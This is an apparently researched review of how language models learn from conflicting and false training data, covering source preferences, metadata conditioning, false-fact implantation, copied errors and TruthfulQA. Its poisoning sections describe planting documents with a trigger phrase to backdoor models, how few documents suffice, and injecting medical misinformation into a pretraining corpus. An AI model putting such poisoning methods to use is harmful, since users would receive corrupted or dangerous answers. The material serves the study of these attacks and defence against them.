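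This mechanism requires only that the model know enough facts to recognise which kind of text it is reading, so false statements don't have to be random or hard to compress. It doesn't make the model prefer the truth in general, because after a series of false statements the best prediction is another false one. It also can't easily explain the small preference in the mathematics experiments, where a problem appears with both a correct and a wrong solution and no earlier text indicates which will follow. Ordinary documents usually do contain such clues, so a model trained on them could learn to separate true from false statements even if compression gives the truth no advantage.

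## How does a model choose between sources that disagree?

A language model can favour one source over another even when their conflicting statements appear equally often. In experiments, models learned which features of a text, such as a source's name, accompany statements that agree with one another elsewhere in the training data, and then favoured new statements with those features. This helps when reliable sources agree with one another, but it leads to errors when a false view is widespread and formally written.

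### Preferences for style and spelling

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of facts, covering birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. Five short texts in one style presented the first set, and five in another style presented the second. A text in the style of a novel might begin "Once upon a time", while one in the style of a newspaper began with the date and place of birth.

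They trained Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in 2023, on all these texts. They then wrote each version of a fact as a short, plain sentence and checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. Both versions were equally common, so a model that only matched frequencies would favour each about half the time.

| Conflicting versions | Comparisons in which the model favoured the first |
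|---|---|
| Newspaper or novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report or novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper or social media | 60.7% |
| Correct or poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report or social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper or scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media or novel | 50.2% |

Even when the test sentences read like a novel, the model favoured newspapers over novels in 64.8% of comparisons. The preference varied by type of fact, from 80.1% for birth dates to 55.0% for employers. In the Pythia family of models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size and was 77.3% at 6.9 billion parameters. Two Chinese models showed similar preferences with Chinese texts.

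These results don't show that the models had learned anything about reliability. Llama 2 learned facts faster from newspaper-style and scientific texts even when nothing contradicted them, so formal texts may just be easier to learn from.

### Invented newspapers

Li and colleagues proposed that a model learns which features accompany statements that the rest of its data supports. They tested this on texts that did not differ in style, each beginning with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper. Newspapers in group A contradicted those in group B about every person.

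For some people, the training data also included texts with no named source, which supported the two versions in a chosen ratio. For the others, the model saw only one text from each group. If the model favoured group A's version for these others, it must have learned the preference from the data about the people with additional texts.

When the additional texts supported both groups equally, the model favoured group A about half the time. Its preference for A grew as the ratio rose towards 9 to 1 in favour of A. The model could also learn a less obvious distinction, between volumes of a single invented newspaper numbered below and above 1,000.

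This goes beyond counting statements about each person, but it fits the ordinary training objective. When nine in ten of the additional texts give group A's version, a model predicts them best by assigning that version a probability of 0.9. If the model applies the same rule to people without additional texts, it will favour group A's version for them too. Training doesn't reward this, because there are no additional texts about those people to predict.

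The same method changed the model's existing preferences. The preference for newspapers disappeared when additional texts supported newspaper-style and novel-style versions equally, and it reversed when they supported the novel versions 9 to 1. Agreement with other texts can therefore override a preference for a style. The researchers did not run an experiment during pretraining, so it is unknown whether such agreement also created the preference at that stage.

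### Tags that mark reliable statements

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) tested whether a preference for more reliable sources changes what a model learns from later texts. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model in two stages.

In the first stage, the model saw questions and answers about famous people, with a random string in place of each name. Separate definitions said whom each string stood for. Every definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings:

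- Definitions with the reliable tag always fitted the answers. One might say that "xyz" was Cleopatra, while an answer elsewhere said that xyz was a queen.
- Definitions with the unreliable tag never fitted. One might say that "abc" was Socrates, while an answer elsewhere said that abc lived in the UK.

In the second stage, the model saw only definitions of new strings, each marked with one of the two tags. Afterward, it answered questions about these strings more accurately if their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but clear across 20 runs. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, and the model had learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from new text.

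The effect first became noticeable at one billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. This may be partly because larger models have learned more facts about the people, such as that Socrates did not live in the UK. Larger batches weakened the effect, and it nearly disappeared when each training step used almost the whole dataset. But overall accuracy also fell, so it is unclear why the effect weakened.

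One possible explanation is that, after the first stage, learning a definition with the reliable tag changes the weights in a way that also helps with related questions. The researchers found that the weight changes that definitions and questions would produce were more similar when the definitions had the reliable tag. The model probably doesn't look up the tag when it answers, since a simple classifier could not tell from the model's internal activations which tag a definition had carried.

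However, when the researchers asked directly for the name behind a string, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable one. Part of the effect may therefore be that the model learns to disregard the unreliable tag. When they combined the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

### Source labels in pretraining

Developers can also add source labels to ordinary pretraining text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this with invented biographies. One eighth of the training text repeated each useful fact 100 times, and the rest described so many other people that few appeared more than once. This extra text reduced the amount of useful knowledge the model stored by a factor of up to 20. When every useful text began with the same special marker, the reduction was a factor of two.

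Allen-Zhu and Li compare the marker to putting "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph. But in their experiment, biographies counted as useful if their facts were repeated often, and the other biographies were not false. The model learned which marker went with repeated information, which could just as well be false.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained language models on real web pages. They put each page's site name before its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so that the finished model could work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way averaged 56.7% on ten tests, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training on the same amount of text. Ordinary training needed 50% more text to reach the same score.

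Replacing each site name with a random string worked equally well, so the benefit didn't depend on recognising reputable names. The model could still have learned which strings marked useful pages, as in the experiment with tags. But Gao and colleagues also suggest a simpler explanation, that the labels help a model organise its training text without distinguishing good sources from bad.

Labels that directly describe quality seem to help less than full web addresses. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained on 60 billion tokens with full web addresses got the same test results as one trained on 100 billion tokens without labels. Neither educational quality scores nor broad topic labels noticeably sped up training. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, more specific topics, such as "technology leader biography", worked almost as well as site names. The level of detail may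 explain the difference, since *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that models learned more about topics from more detailed labels.

Source labels let users steer a model. When Gao and colleagues put the address of the trivia site Fact Monster before common-sense questions, their model scored 60.9%, compared with 53.6% with the address of the message board 4chan and 54.7% with no address. The model had evidently learned that different sites tend to have different kinds of answers, and without an address it lacks that cue about which kind to give.

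### Sources named in a prompt

Many AI systems search for documents and put them in the prompt, so a model may have to choose between sources while it answers. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting tables about fictional people, places and things, and attributed each table to an invented source. Overall, the models favoured government agencies most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 favoured both agencies and newspapers over individuals and social media users.

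Repetition easily overturned this ranking. When the prompt contained a social media user's table twice and a government table once, all the models favoured the social media table, although the second copy added no evidence. But when two users supported the same table and the prompt showed it only once, the models still favoured the government table. Repeating a table therefore influenced the models more than adding a second source for it. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

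Models also differ in how much they respond to explicit statements about a source's reliability. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attributed wrong answers to a source and varied how reliable the prompt said the source was. As the stated reliability rose from 20% to 90%, Gemma went from following the source 1.3% of the time to 58.6%, Claude from 2.6% to 20.3%, and GPT-5.4 only from 7.4% to 9.6%.

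Some models follow advice that they should ignore. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) told models that a predictor was right 25% of the time on four-option questions, which is no better than guessing. Gemma and Qwen still shifted substantially towards the predictor's answer. They did so even when told that the predictor was never right, which is a reason to reject its answer.

### Where a network stores conflicting facts

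A model that favours one version of a fact can still retain the other. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained four language models on two contradictory biographies of each of 1,000 fictional people. The two versions named different universities or employers. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model without the contradictions.

They then estimated what each model would answer if it stopped at an earlier layer. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both copies grew steadily more certain until about layer 40. After that, the copy without contradictions continued to grow more certain, while the other grew less certain as a second answer gained probability. The other three models also showed the conflict only in their last few layers.

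Pham and colleagues could often switch a model to the other answer by changing its internal activity. Attention heads are small components that pass information between words, and the most effective method overall strengthened the signals from 30 heads that supported the other answer. This changed the answer in 84% to 99% of cases with the fictional people, so the rejected fact was usually still in the network. It worked in only 48% to 78% of cases when the conflict was about real-world facts.

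They found no single set of components that resolved conflicts in general. Their results suggest that separate components retrieve each fact and the stronger signal determines the answer, although a more thorough search might find a shared mechanism. The study did not vary the sources, so it doesn't show how preferring one source would affect these signals.

### When agreement is a poor guide

Agreement with other texts can help distinguish accurate sources from inaccurate ones, though it is not the same as accuracy. Suppose the most common view in a corpus is right on 95% of questions. A journal that is always right agrees with that view 95% of the time. A website that is right on 70% of questions, with errors scattered at random, agrees with it about two thirds of the time. A model that rates sources by agreement would therefore favour the journal, even on questions where each has published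 one article.

But a website that always repeats the common view agrees with it 100% of the time, so it would rank above the journal. The model would then favour the wrong source on the 5% of questions where the common view is wrong. Dawid and Skene's method for combining labellers has the same weakness. It can rate sources as reliable because they agree with one another, even if they share a coherent false rule like the one in Krestnikov's mathematics experiments.

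A model can also rely on a usually correct source when that source is wrong. In one test, Krasheninnikov and colleagues made the reliable tag correct for 95% of definitions and the unreliable tag correct for 5%. The model relied more on false definitions with the reliable tag than on true ones with the unreliable tag, even though the answers in its training data contradicted the false ones. The researchers warn that widespread conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could mislead models in a similar way, because so many texts seem to support them.

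The mere appearance of authority may matter less. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a model on thousands of documents that supported the same false claim. It made no difference whether the documents cited well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none at all. Replacing technical language with everyday language somewhat weakened the effect on some tests, but making the documents more consistent and direct mattered more. Because the documents all supported the same claim, distinguishing between sources was less useful than it would be in a corpus where they disagree.

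## What happens when false facts are added to a model's training data?

A model that trains on enough documents repeating the same false fact usually starts to state it. Whether the model also uses the false fact in decisions, or sticks to it when challenged, depends on how plausible the fact is and how varied the documents are.

In these experiments, researchers choose a falsehood and repeat it across many documents, so the errors are consistent, unlike random noise.

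The effect also depends on the stage of training, so results from one stage may not hold at another. In pretraining from scratch, the false documents are a tiny part of a huge corpus. In continued pretraining, a model that usually already knows the truth trains on more text. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it trains on thousands of generated articles that describe a world in which the falsehood is true.

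### False facts in pretraining from scratch

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them from planted documents. In one experiment, the planted documents were short dialogues that always gave the wrong answer to a comparison, for example that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile, or always preferred one brand to another. The researchers then gave the models ordinary chatbot post-training and tested them on reworded versions of the questions.

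After post-training, the models still favoured the planted answers more often than models that had never trained on them. The largest model answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California and gave false areas for both. However, the planted text came to about 100 million tokens for 100 comparisons, or at least a million tokens each.

A much smaller share can also do harm. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), researchers replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a popular training dataset, with medical misinformation. According to NYU Langone, a medical centre in New York, this significantly increased the risk of medical harm.

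### Does the number or the share of false documents matter?

A tiny share of the training data can be a lot of text, since 0.001% of a trillion tokens is ten million tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and gave the larger ones proportionally more ordinary text. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

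At every model size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens and 0.0035% of the smallest model's. The number of documents also mattered more during fine-tuning than their share of the data.

This result may not carry over to false facts. Ordinary text presumably never contained the trigger phrase, so gibberish always followed it, whatever the size of the corpus. But a corpus usually contains true statements that contradict a false fact, and a larger corpus contains more of them.

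Suppose 1,000 documents name the right capital of a country and 250 name the same wrong one, so 20% of the statements are false. If the corpus were twenty times larger but had the same 250 false documents, only about 1% would be false. But if only ten documents correctly named the capital of an obscure territory, 250 false ones would make up 96% of the total. A fixed number of false documents is therefore more likely to be enough to make a model learn a wrong answer about an obscure subject than about a well-known one.

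Models also learn true facts from documents that don't state them directly. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) repeated short stretches of pretraining in which OLMo 2, an open model, had first learned certain facts, but left out documents that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. Accuracy on those facts fell, but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always gave the most common answer. Only removing every document that mentioned either part stopped the model from learning the facts. This suggests that a false claim about a familiar subject competes with a lot of indirect evidence, although the researchers didn't add any false facts to the data.

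### Changing the share of false statements about a fact

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, varied the share of false statements in continued pretraining. They used 52 questions, each with a true answer and one plausible false one, such as "cheetah" and "tiger" for the fastest animal. They put both answers into texts styled as news reports, forum posts, encyclopedia entries and other kinds of writing, then trained four Qwen2.5 models on these texts alone.

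| Share of the training text that was false | Responses that gave the false answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

The paper's abstract gives the figure of over 55% for all shares from 50% to 100%, but the detailed results show it only for the two highest.

For most mixtures of true and false text, about a quarter to a third of responses matched neither the true answer nor the false one. The true answer was therefore probably still somewhat more common than the false one when the amounts of true and false text were equal. This difference may come from the models' original pretraining, so it isn't evidence that the new training favoured true answers.

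Answers often switched suddenly after long periods with little change. At first, the models could give coherent reasons for their new answers, for example that helium has four protons. With more training, the false answers remained but the reasons broke down into repetition, so training on this narrow corpus had damaged more than the models' knowledge of facts. Correct answers also became rarer when the researchers asked the questions in Russian, but more responses were neither the correct answer nor the false one.

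### Stating a false fact and acting on it

A model that outputs a false fact may still make the right decision. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on 1,000 false statements about each of several capitals, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and trained copies on matching true statements for comparison.

They then tested the models in two ways. The direct test checked whether a model gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one when completing a sentence. The other test was a game with eight cities on a board. The model answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities, and a fixed rule chose the city that best fitted its answers. The rule could correct one wrong answer.

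| Model | False capital in direct test | False choice in game after true training | False choice in game after false training | Correct choice in game after true training | Correct choice in game after false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
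| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

All eight models chose the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests, but training on false facts raised the rate of false choices in the game by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

The rule's ability to correct a wrong answer explains only part of this gap. On a single question that separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest model favoured the false side on 42% of boards after training on false facts, compared with 27% to 29% after training on true ones. Learning to complete a sentence with "Berlin" apparently has much less effect on answers to differently worded questions.

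Counting false choices also understates the damage. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26 points, while its false choices rose by only 10. The rule can choose a third city if some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin.

The direct test can also miss a problem. After 500 false statements per capital, the smallest model still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the model's choice changed from the true capital to the false one. Training on the false statements had greatly reduced the model's preference for the true capital without reversing it.

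### A false story that outlasted its number

Tian and Rizoiu also studied real misinformation about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Facebook posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. Police said 183 people had faced legal action, but only 24 had been charged over deliberately lit fires.

The researchers trained copies of a Qwen3.5 model on these posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text. They then asked each copy for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. In 15 of 36 answers, the copies trained on the posts claimed that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 answers after training on corrected text and 1 after neutral text. Most of the prompts that produced the claim didn't mention arson. Only 7 of the 15 answers gave the number 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other 8. Results varied a lot across the three training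 runs on the posts, which produced the claim in 2, 5 and 8 of 12 answers.

A second experiment varied the number and the wording separately. When the training text described "arrests for arson", the models made that claim in 58% of answers if the text gave the correct number, 24, and in 67% if it gave the false number, 183. They never made the claim when the text gave 183 but correctly described charges. The models could therefore learn either error without the other.

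Models trained on the original posts also gave the number 183 less often as training continued, but decisions based on the number remained poor. When asked how many people had been charged, the models answered 183 in 22 of 48 replies at first and in 3 of 48 later. The share of replies on the wrong side of two thresholds, 50 and 100, rose from 81% to 90%. Models trained on neutral text were also wrong 71% of the time, so the posts caused only part of this error.

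### What correction repairs

Models still repeated the false statements after later training that left them out. In one test with the capitals, a model gave the false capital on 121 of 165 prompts before further training on other countries and on 146 afterwards.

Later training on true statements restored the direct answers. In one experiment, models were first trained on false statements in place of the true ones. After training on the true statements, they favoured the true capital in 96% to 100% of direct comparisons but chose correctly in only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than guessing. Models trained on true statements from the start, then given the same extra training, chose correctly in 88.4% of games.

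The corrected models seldom chose the false capital, but their yes-or-no answers had become almost uninformative. When the original training had included both true and false statements, game accuracy after correction was 82.7%, so the models kept most of their ability to decide correctly. These results come from one model with three runs per condition. Llama and Gemma models lost accuracy after correction even when they had never trained on the false statements, so their results can't show how much damage the falsehoods caused.

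### Detailed stories and plausible facts

The statements about capitals were short and similar. Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on much more varied text, with 40,000 synthetic documents for each false fact and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They tested 24 false facts in four groups:

- events after the model's original training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group
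- plausible but false earlier events, such as a golfer rejecting a move to another tour
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane
- blatant errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law

The models often used these facts indirectly. For example, one set of documents gave the standard temperature for baking cakes as 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers then asked the models for oven-control code, bakery safety rules and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Answers to such requests usually fitted the false fact, although blatantly false facts had less effect on practical tasks.

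Paraphrases of one description worked about as well as varied documents for direct questions, but much less well for indirect ones. This may partly explain why the repetitive statements about capitals had so little effect on the game.

The models also kept repeating most of the false facts when challenged. False answers became only slightly less common when the models were told that they had been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, and most remained after four rounds of argument with another model. In a separate test, letting Qwen3-32B reason for longer made little difference.

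Training on blatantly false facts had less robust effects. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability the model assigned to a false answer before training explained nearly 60% of the variation in the training's success on most tests.

The researchers also checked whether the network represented the false facts internally in the same way as real knowledge. A simple classifier that separated true statements from false ones usually labelled the new facts true. A stricter classifier could still pick out most of them, but not the most plausible ones. It may have detected other features of the synthetic text, so its success doesn't show that the model treated those facts as false.

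The models typically adopted the false facts after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and blatant errors required more. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents, but their models didn't have to replace an answer they had already learned.

Repeating documents could partly substitute for adding new ones. With total training held constant, 2,000 documents seen many times worked about as well as 40,000 seen once for plausible facts, but not for blatant errors. The effect of adding unrelated text is less clear. Slocum and colleagues found that it could leave the false answers largely intact, while *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that it affected how closely answers matched the false fact.

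### Documents that carry a warning

Warnings did surprisingly little to stop models from learning false claims. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. In another version, they also listed the false parts. Both notices reduced the learning of blatant errors but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. Models could identify the documents as false from the notice when asked, yet still learn the claims.

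One likely reason is that even with a warning, the rest of the document still presents the falsehood as true, and training rewards the model for predicting that text. The reliability tags described earlier were different because other training examples showed which tagged statements were correct.

Instructions did work when the researchers trained a model on conversations that began by stating that certain claims were false and telling the model to pretend they were true. When they later removed the instructions, the model no longer gave the false answers. They suggest that the model had learned the claims as part of a role. This worked less well with ordinary documents.

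### Effects beyond the chosen fact

Training on one false fact can change how a model treats other claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026), fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on documents about a single false fact made the model worse at telling real things from invented ones, although its scores on three standard ability tests hardly changed.

They also trained one model on documents about 10,000 false facts, stating the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt before each document. When they put a new false fact there, the model answered simple questions as if it were true 86% of the time, without mentioning the prompt as its source, compared with 9% for the original model. Training on 100 facts was enough to raise the figure to 65%, so the model had learned a general tendency to accept whatever appeared in that part of the prompt.

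## What do these results predict about errors in human text?

When a language model trains on human text, scattered mistakes should mostly cancel out, but widely shared misconceptions should persist. Evidence from real corpora and models broadly supports both predictions. But a model's answers also depend on the prompt and on later training, so the model may rarely repeat a falsehood that is common in the corpus.

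| Kind of error | Predicted outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent slips, such as typing errors and misremembered dates | They cancel if enough documents state the fact | Mostly indirect: random gibberish does little harm, and models know frequently stated facts better |
| Shared misconceptions | They persist | Early models repeated them, larger ones more often, but newer models do much better |
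| Copied errors | Copies add no evidence about the truth, but they make the error more frequent | Ten identical copies taught a model about as much as ten paraphrases |
| Errors typical of a community or style | The model learns them as part of that context | A little fine-tuning on some misconceptions changed answers about others |
| Errors more common than the truth | The truth wins only if something besides frequency marks it | In an arithmetic experiment, truthfulness carried over only when truthful writers formed a group |

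### Random noise and scattered slips

Web text contains gibberish from decoding errors and neglected websites. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (Ru, Xie and colleagues, 2025) measured the harm by training small GPT-2 models on web pages mixed with random tokens. The loss on clean text rose by 0.2% when 5% of the data was random, and by only about 1% when 20% was random.

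This result is weaker evidence for cancellation than it seems. Ru and colleagues explain it by assuming that gibberish and ordinary text never begin the same way. Under that assumption, learning to continue gibberish hardly affects how a model continues a normal sentence, much as pictures of static did no noticeable harm to image classifiers. But a wrong date appears in a normal sentence, where it competes directly with the right date.

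Even gibberish in the training text does some harm. Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, found that models learn to use corrupted tokens to predict other corrupted tokens. A short warm-up on artificial sequences made them do this less, and let a one-billion-parameter model reach the same loss with up to 49% less text. The warm-up also helped on cleaner web text, so the 49% figure doesn't measure the harm done by noise.

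Studies of real corpora show that models are more likely to recall a fact correctly when more documents state it. *NanoKnow* (2026) counted the pretraining documents that contained the answer to each test question. The model was more than twice as accurate on questions with over 50 such documents as on those with one to five. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a similar relationship across languages.

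Cancellation would produce this pattern, because one slip matters less when 50 other documents are right. But a model needs repeated exposure to remember even a fact that nobody contradicts, so these counts fit both explanations. The best evidence that factual slips cancel still comes from the controlled experiments with invented facts and mathematics problems.

### Shared misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the best-known test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only "You smash a mirror", which is true but unhelpful, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

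A person with internet access gave true answers to 94% of a sample of the questions, while the best model gave true answers to 58% of the full set. Larger models generally did worse than smaller models in the same family.

| Model and prompt | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million | 43.6% | 54.3% | 10.3% |
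| GPT-J, 6 billion | 26.8% | 90.0% | 18.2% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, prompt encouraging truthfulness | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, prompt discouraging truthfulness | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

The smaller models' advantage came partly from vagueness, since answers like "no comment" count as true. Larger models gave more false answers but also slightly more answers that were both true and informative. Vagueness doesn't fully explain the gap, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where no model clearly beat guessing.

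Lin and colleagues call these answers imitative falsehoods, meaning false statements that are likely in the training text. They distinguish such answers from failures to learn, such as GPT-3's answer of 14812 for 1241 × 123 (the correct product is 152,643). A larger model should make fewer mistakes of the second kind but imitate human falsehoods better.

The researchers discarded many questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which could have exaggerated the trend. But GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which they had not used to select questions, showed the same trend. Rewording the questions changed little. When the researchers edited one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. These checks make imitation the most likely explanation for a large part of the result.

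Lin and colleagues later added results for newer models, several of which reversed the trend and improved with size at the largest scales. These models also had other advantages, such as fine-tuning on human preferences or more carefully filtered text. Anthropic trained its model to respond as if it had been given a prompt for honesty, and without that training, larger versions still did worse than smaller ones.

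*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a later blog post by the test's creators, reports that even models without post-training now seem to improve with size, though they still score well below post-trained models of the same general ability. According to the post, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model tested, was probably close to human performance on a new version of the test with two choices per question.

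Multiple-choice scores can overstate truthfulness. In the original version, several wrong options often paraphrased one another, so a model could rule them out without knowing the answer. The creators found little sign that models were doing this but introduced the two-choice version to prevent it.

That version has shortcuts too. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that used only six features of the wording, mainly the number of negations. It separated true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions. They also cite a small language model that reached 83% after training on the answer choices alone, although some of that accuracy may come from real knowledge. They released a smaller set of 476 questions on which their six features are almost useless.

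These shortcuts don't explain the original results, in which models wrote their own answers. But developers may also use TruthfulQA or similar questions to guide post-training, so a high score is weaker evidence about misconceptions the test leaves out.

### Copied errors

Copying is common in news articles. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, linked 18.9% of 200,000 English articles to a near-copy at another outlet. They classified 150 of the pairs and judged 82% to be real cases of copying or shared content. Most were news-agency stories or articles that newspapers with the same owner had shared.

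In a vote among sources, a thousand reprints of one story should count as one vote, but ordinary training doesn't adjust for copies. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about fictional subjects into the training data of a seven-billion-parameter model. Each passage appeared ten times, either as identical copies or as paraphrases. The copies at first raised the probability of the facts more than the paraphrases did, but the gains faded faster. By the end, the two methods had similar effects.

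Developers can filter out many duplicate documents before training. Suppose 50 writers independently give the right date for an event, while 200 newspapers print an agency story with the wrong one. The wrong date then appears in 80% of the documents. If the developers keep only one copy of the agency story, that share falls to 2%. But if half of the newspapers reworded the story and the filter misses their versions, 101 documents with the wrong date remain, or 67% of the total.

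Rewording defeats common filters. Metales and colleagues used MinHash, a standard method that looks for shared sequences of words. It matched 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals but none of the 600 versions reworded by language models. A test based on names, numbers and other details caught most of the reworded versions, but it recognised only 17% of a sample of real articles that drew on the same source in different words.

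*FineWeb2* (2025) reports that removing duplicates generally improved models, and that giving extra weight to documents that originally had many copies improved them further. One likely reason is that people repost articles they think highly of, as *LLM360 K2* (2025) suggests. The number of copies may therefore indicate a document's quality, even though the copies don't independently confirm its claims.

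Repetition eventually stops helping a model learn. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), performance improved up to about 20 exposures to the same text, then fell sharply. With paraphrases, models with at least seven billion parameters kept improving until about 40 exposures. Identical copies can therefore help a model less than paraphrases do, but this is because the model overfits, not because it detects that the copies share a source.

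Copies of a false report in a prompt can also mislead a model. Metales and colleagues asked models to judge false claims about invented people. When they showed three identical reports from different outlets instead of one, the share of false claims accepted rose from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% for phi4. A note that all the reports came from one wire story made no significant difference to either model. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims, but it also rejected the true ones.

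The nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is a copied error that has reached real language models. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to two unrelated accidents. Scanning software joined words from neighbouring columns of a 1950s paper, and decades later a probable translation error from Farsi produced the same phrase. GPT-3 consistently completed excerpts from the original papers with it, while the older GPT-2 did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Because the prompts came from the affected papers, GPT-3 may have been recalling those passages, so the test doesn't show that it would use the phrase elsewhere.

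### Errors that belong to a group of writers

If a false belief is typical of one group of writers, a model can predict text best by learning to recognise that group. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models also group writers more broadly. Writers who are truthful about different subjects may share a style or certain beliefs. A model could then learn what truthful writers have in common, even if no single writer is right about everything.

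They tested this by fine-tuning Alpaca, an early chatbot, on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions and then asking it others. An automated judge rated 39% of its answers as true before this training and 74% afterwards. Training on false answers lowered the figure to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia brought no improvement. The true answers taught Alpaca little that was relevant to the new questions, so the training had probably changed which kind of writer Alpaca imitated.

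Another explanation is that TruthfulQA allows shortcuts. The right answer is often "no", so Alpaca may partly have learned to deny whatever a question assumed. On a separate set of misconceptions, its score rose only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. Training on false answers still lowered that score to 31%, so at least that effect carried over to the separate set.

An arithmetic experiment by Joshi and colleagues avoids this problem. They trained a small model on equations from simulated writers. Each of four operators had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction. In one version, two writers nearly always used the true meanings and a third nearly always used the false ones. The training data also included new writers who used three of the four operators. If a new writer had used the true meanings for those three, the model tended to use the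 true meaning for the fourth.

In the other version, each original writer was truthful about only two operators, with little overlap between writers. The operators' true meanings still appeared in the data, but the model no longer reliably generalized truthfulness to new writers. It usually gave false answers for the most truthful new writer, because the most similar original writer was wrong about the fourth operator.

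In the version with a truthful group, simple classifiers could recover the true answer from the model's internal activity at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79% of the time, whichever kind of writer the equation named. Because that activity contained both answers, later training might only have to change which one the model selects. The experiment made the task easier by naming the writer at the start of each equation, whereas real documents often give only indirect clues about who wrote them.

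### When most writers are wrong

A model that can recognise different groups of writers could give a true answer even when that answer is rare in its corpus. Suppose 900 casual posts and 100 reference articles answer a question, and 5% of the posts and 90% of the articles are right. The right answer then appears in only 135 of the 1,000 documents, so a model that ignored the difference between posts and articles would give it a probability of 13.5%. A model that recognised the difference would give it 90% when continuing a reference article and 5% when continuing a post.

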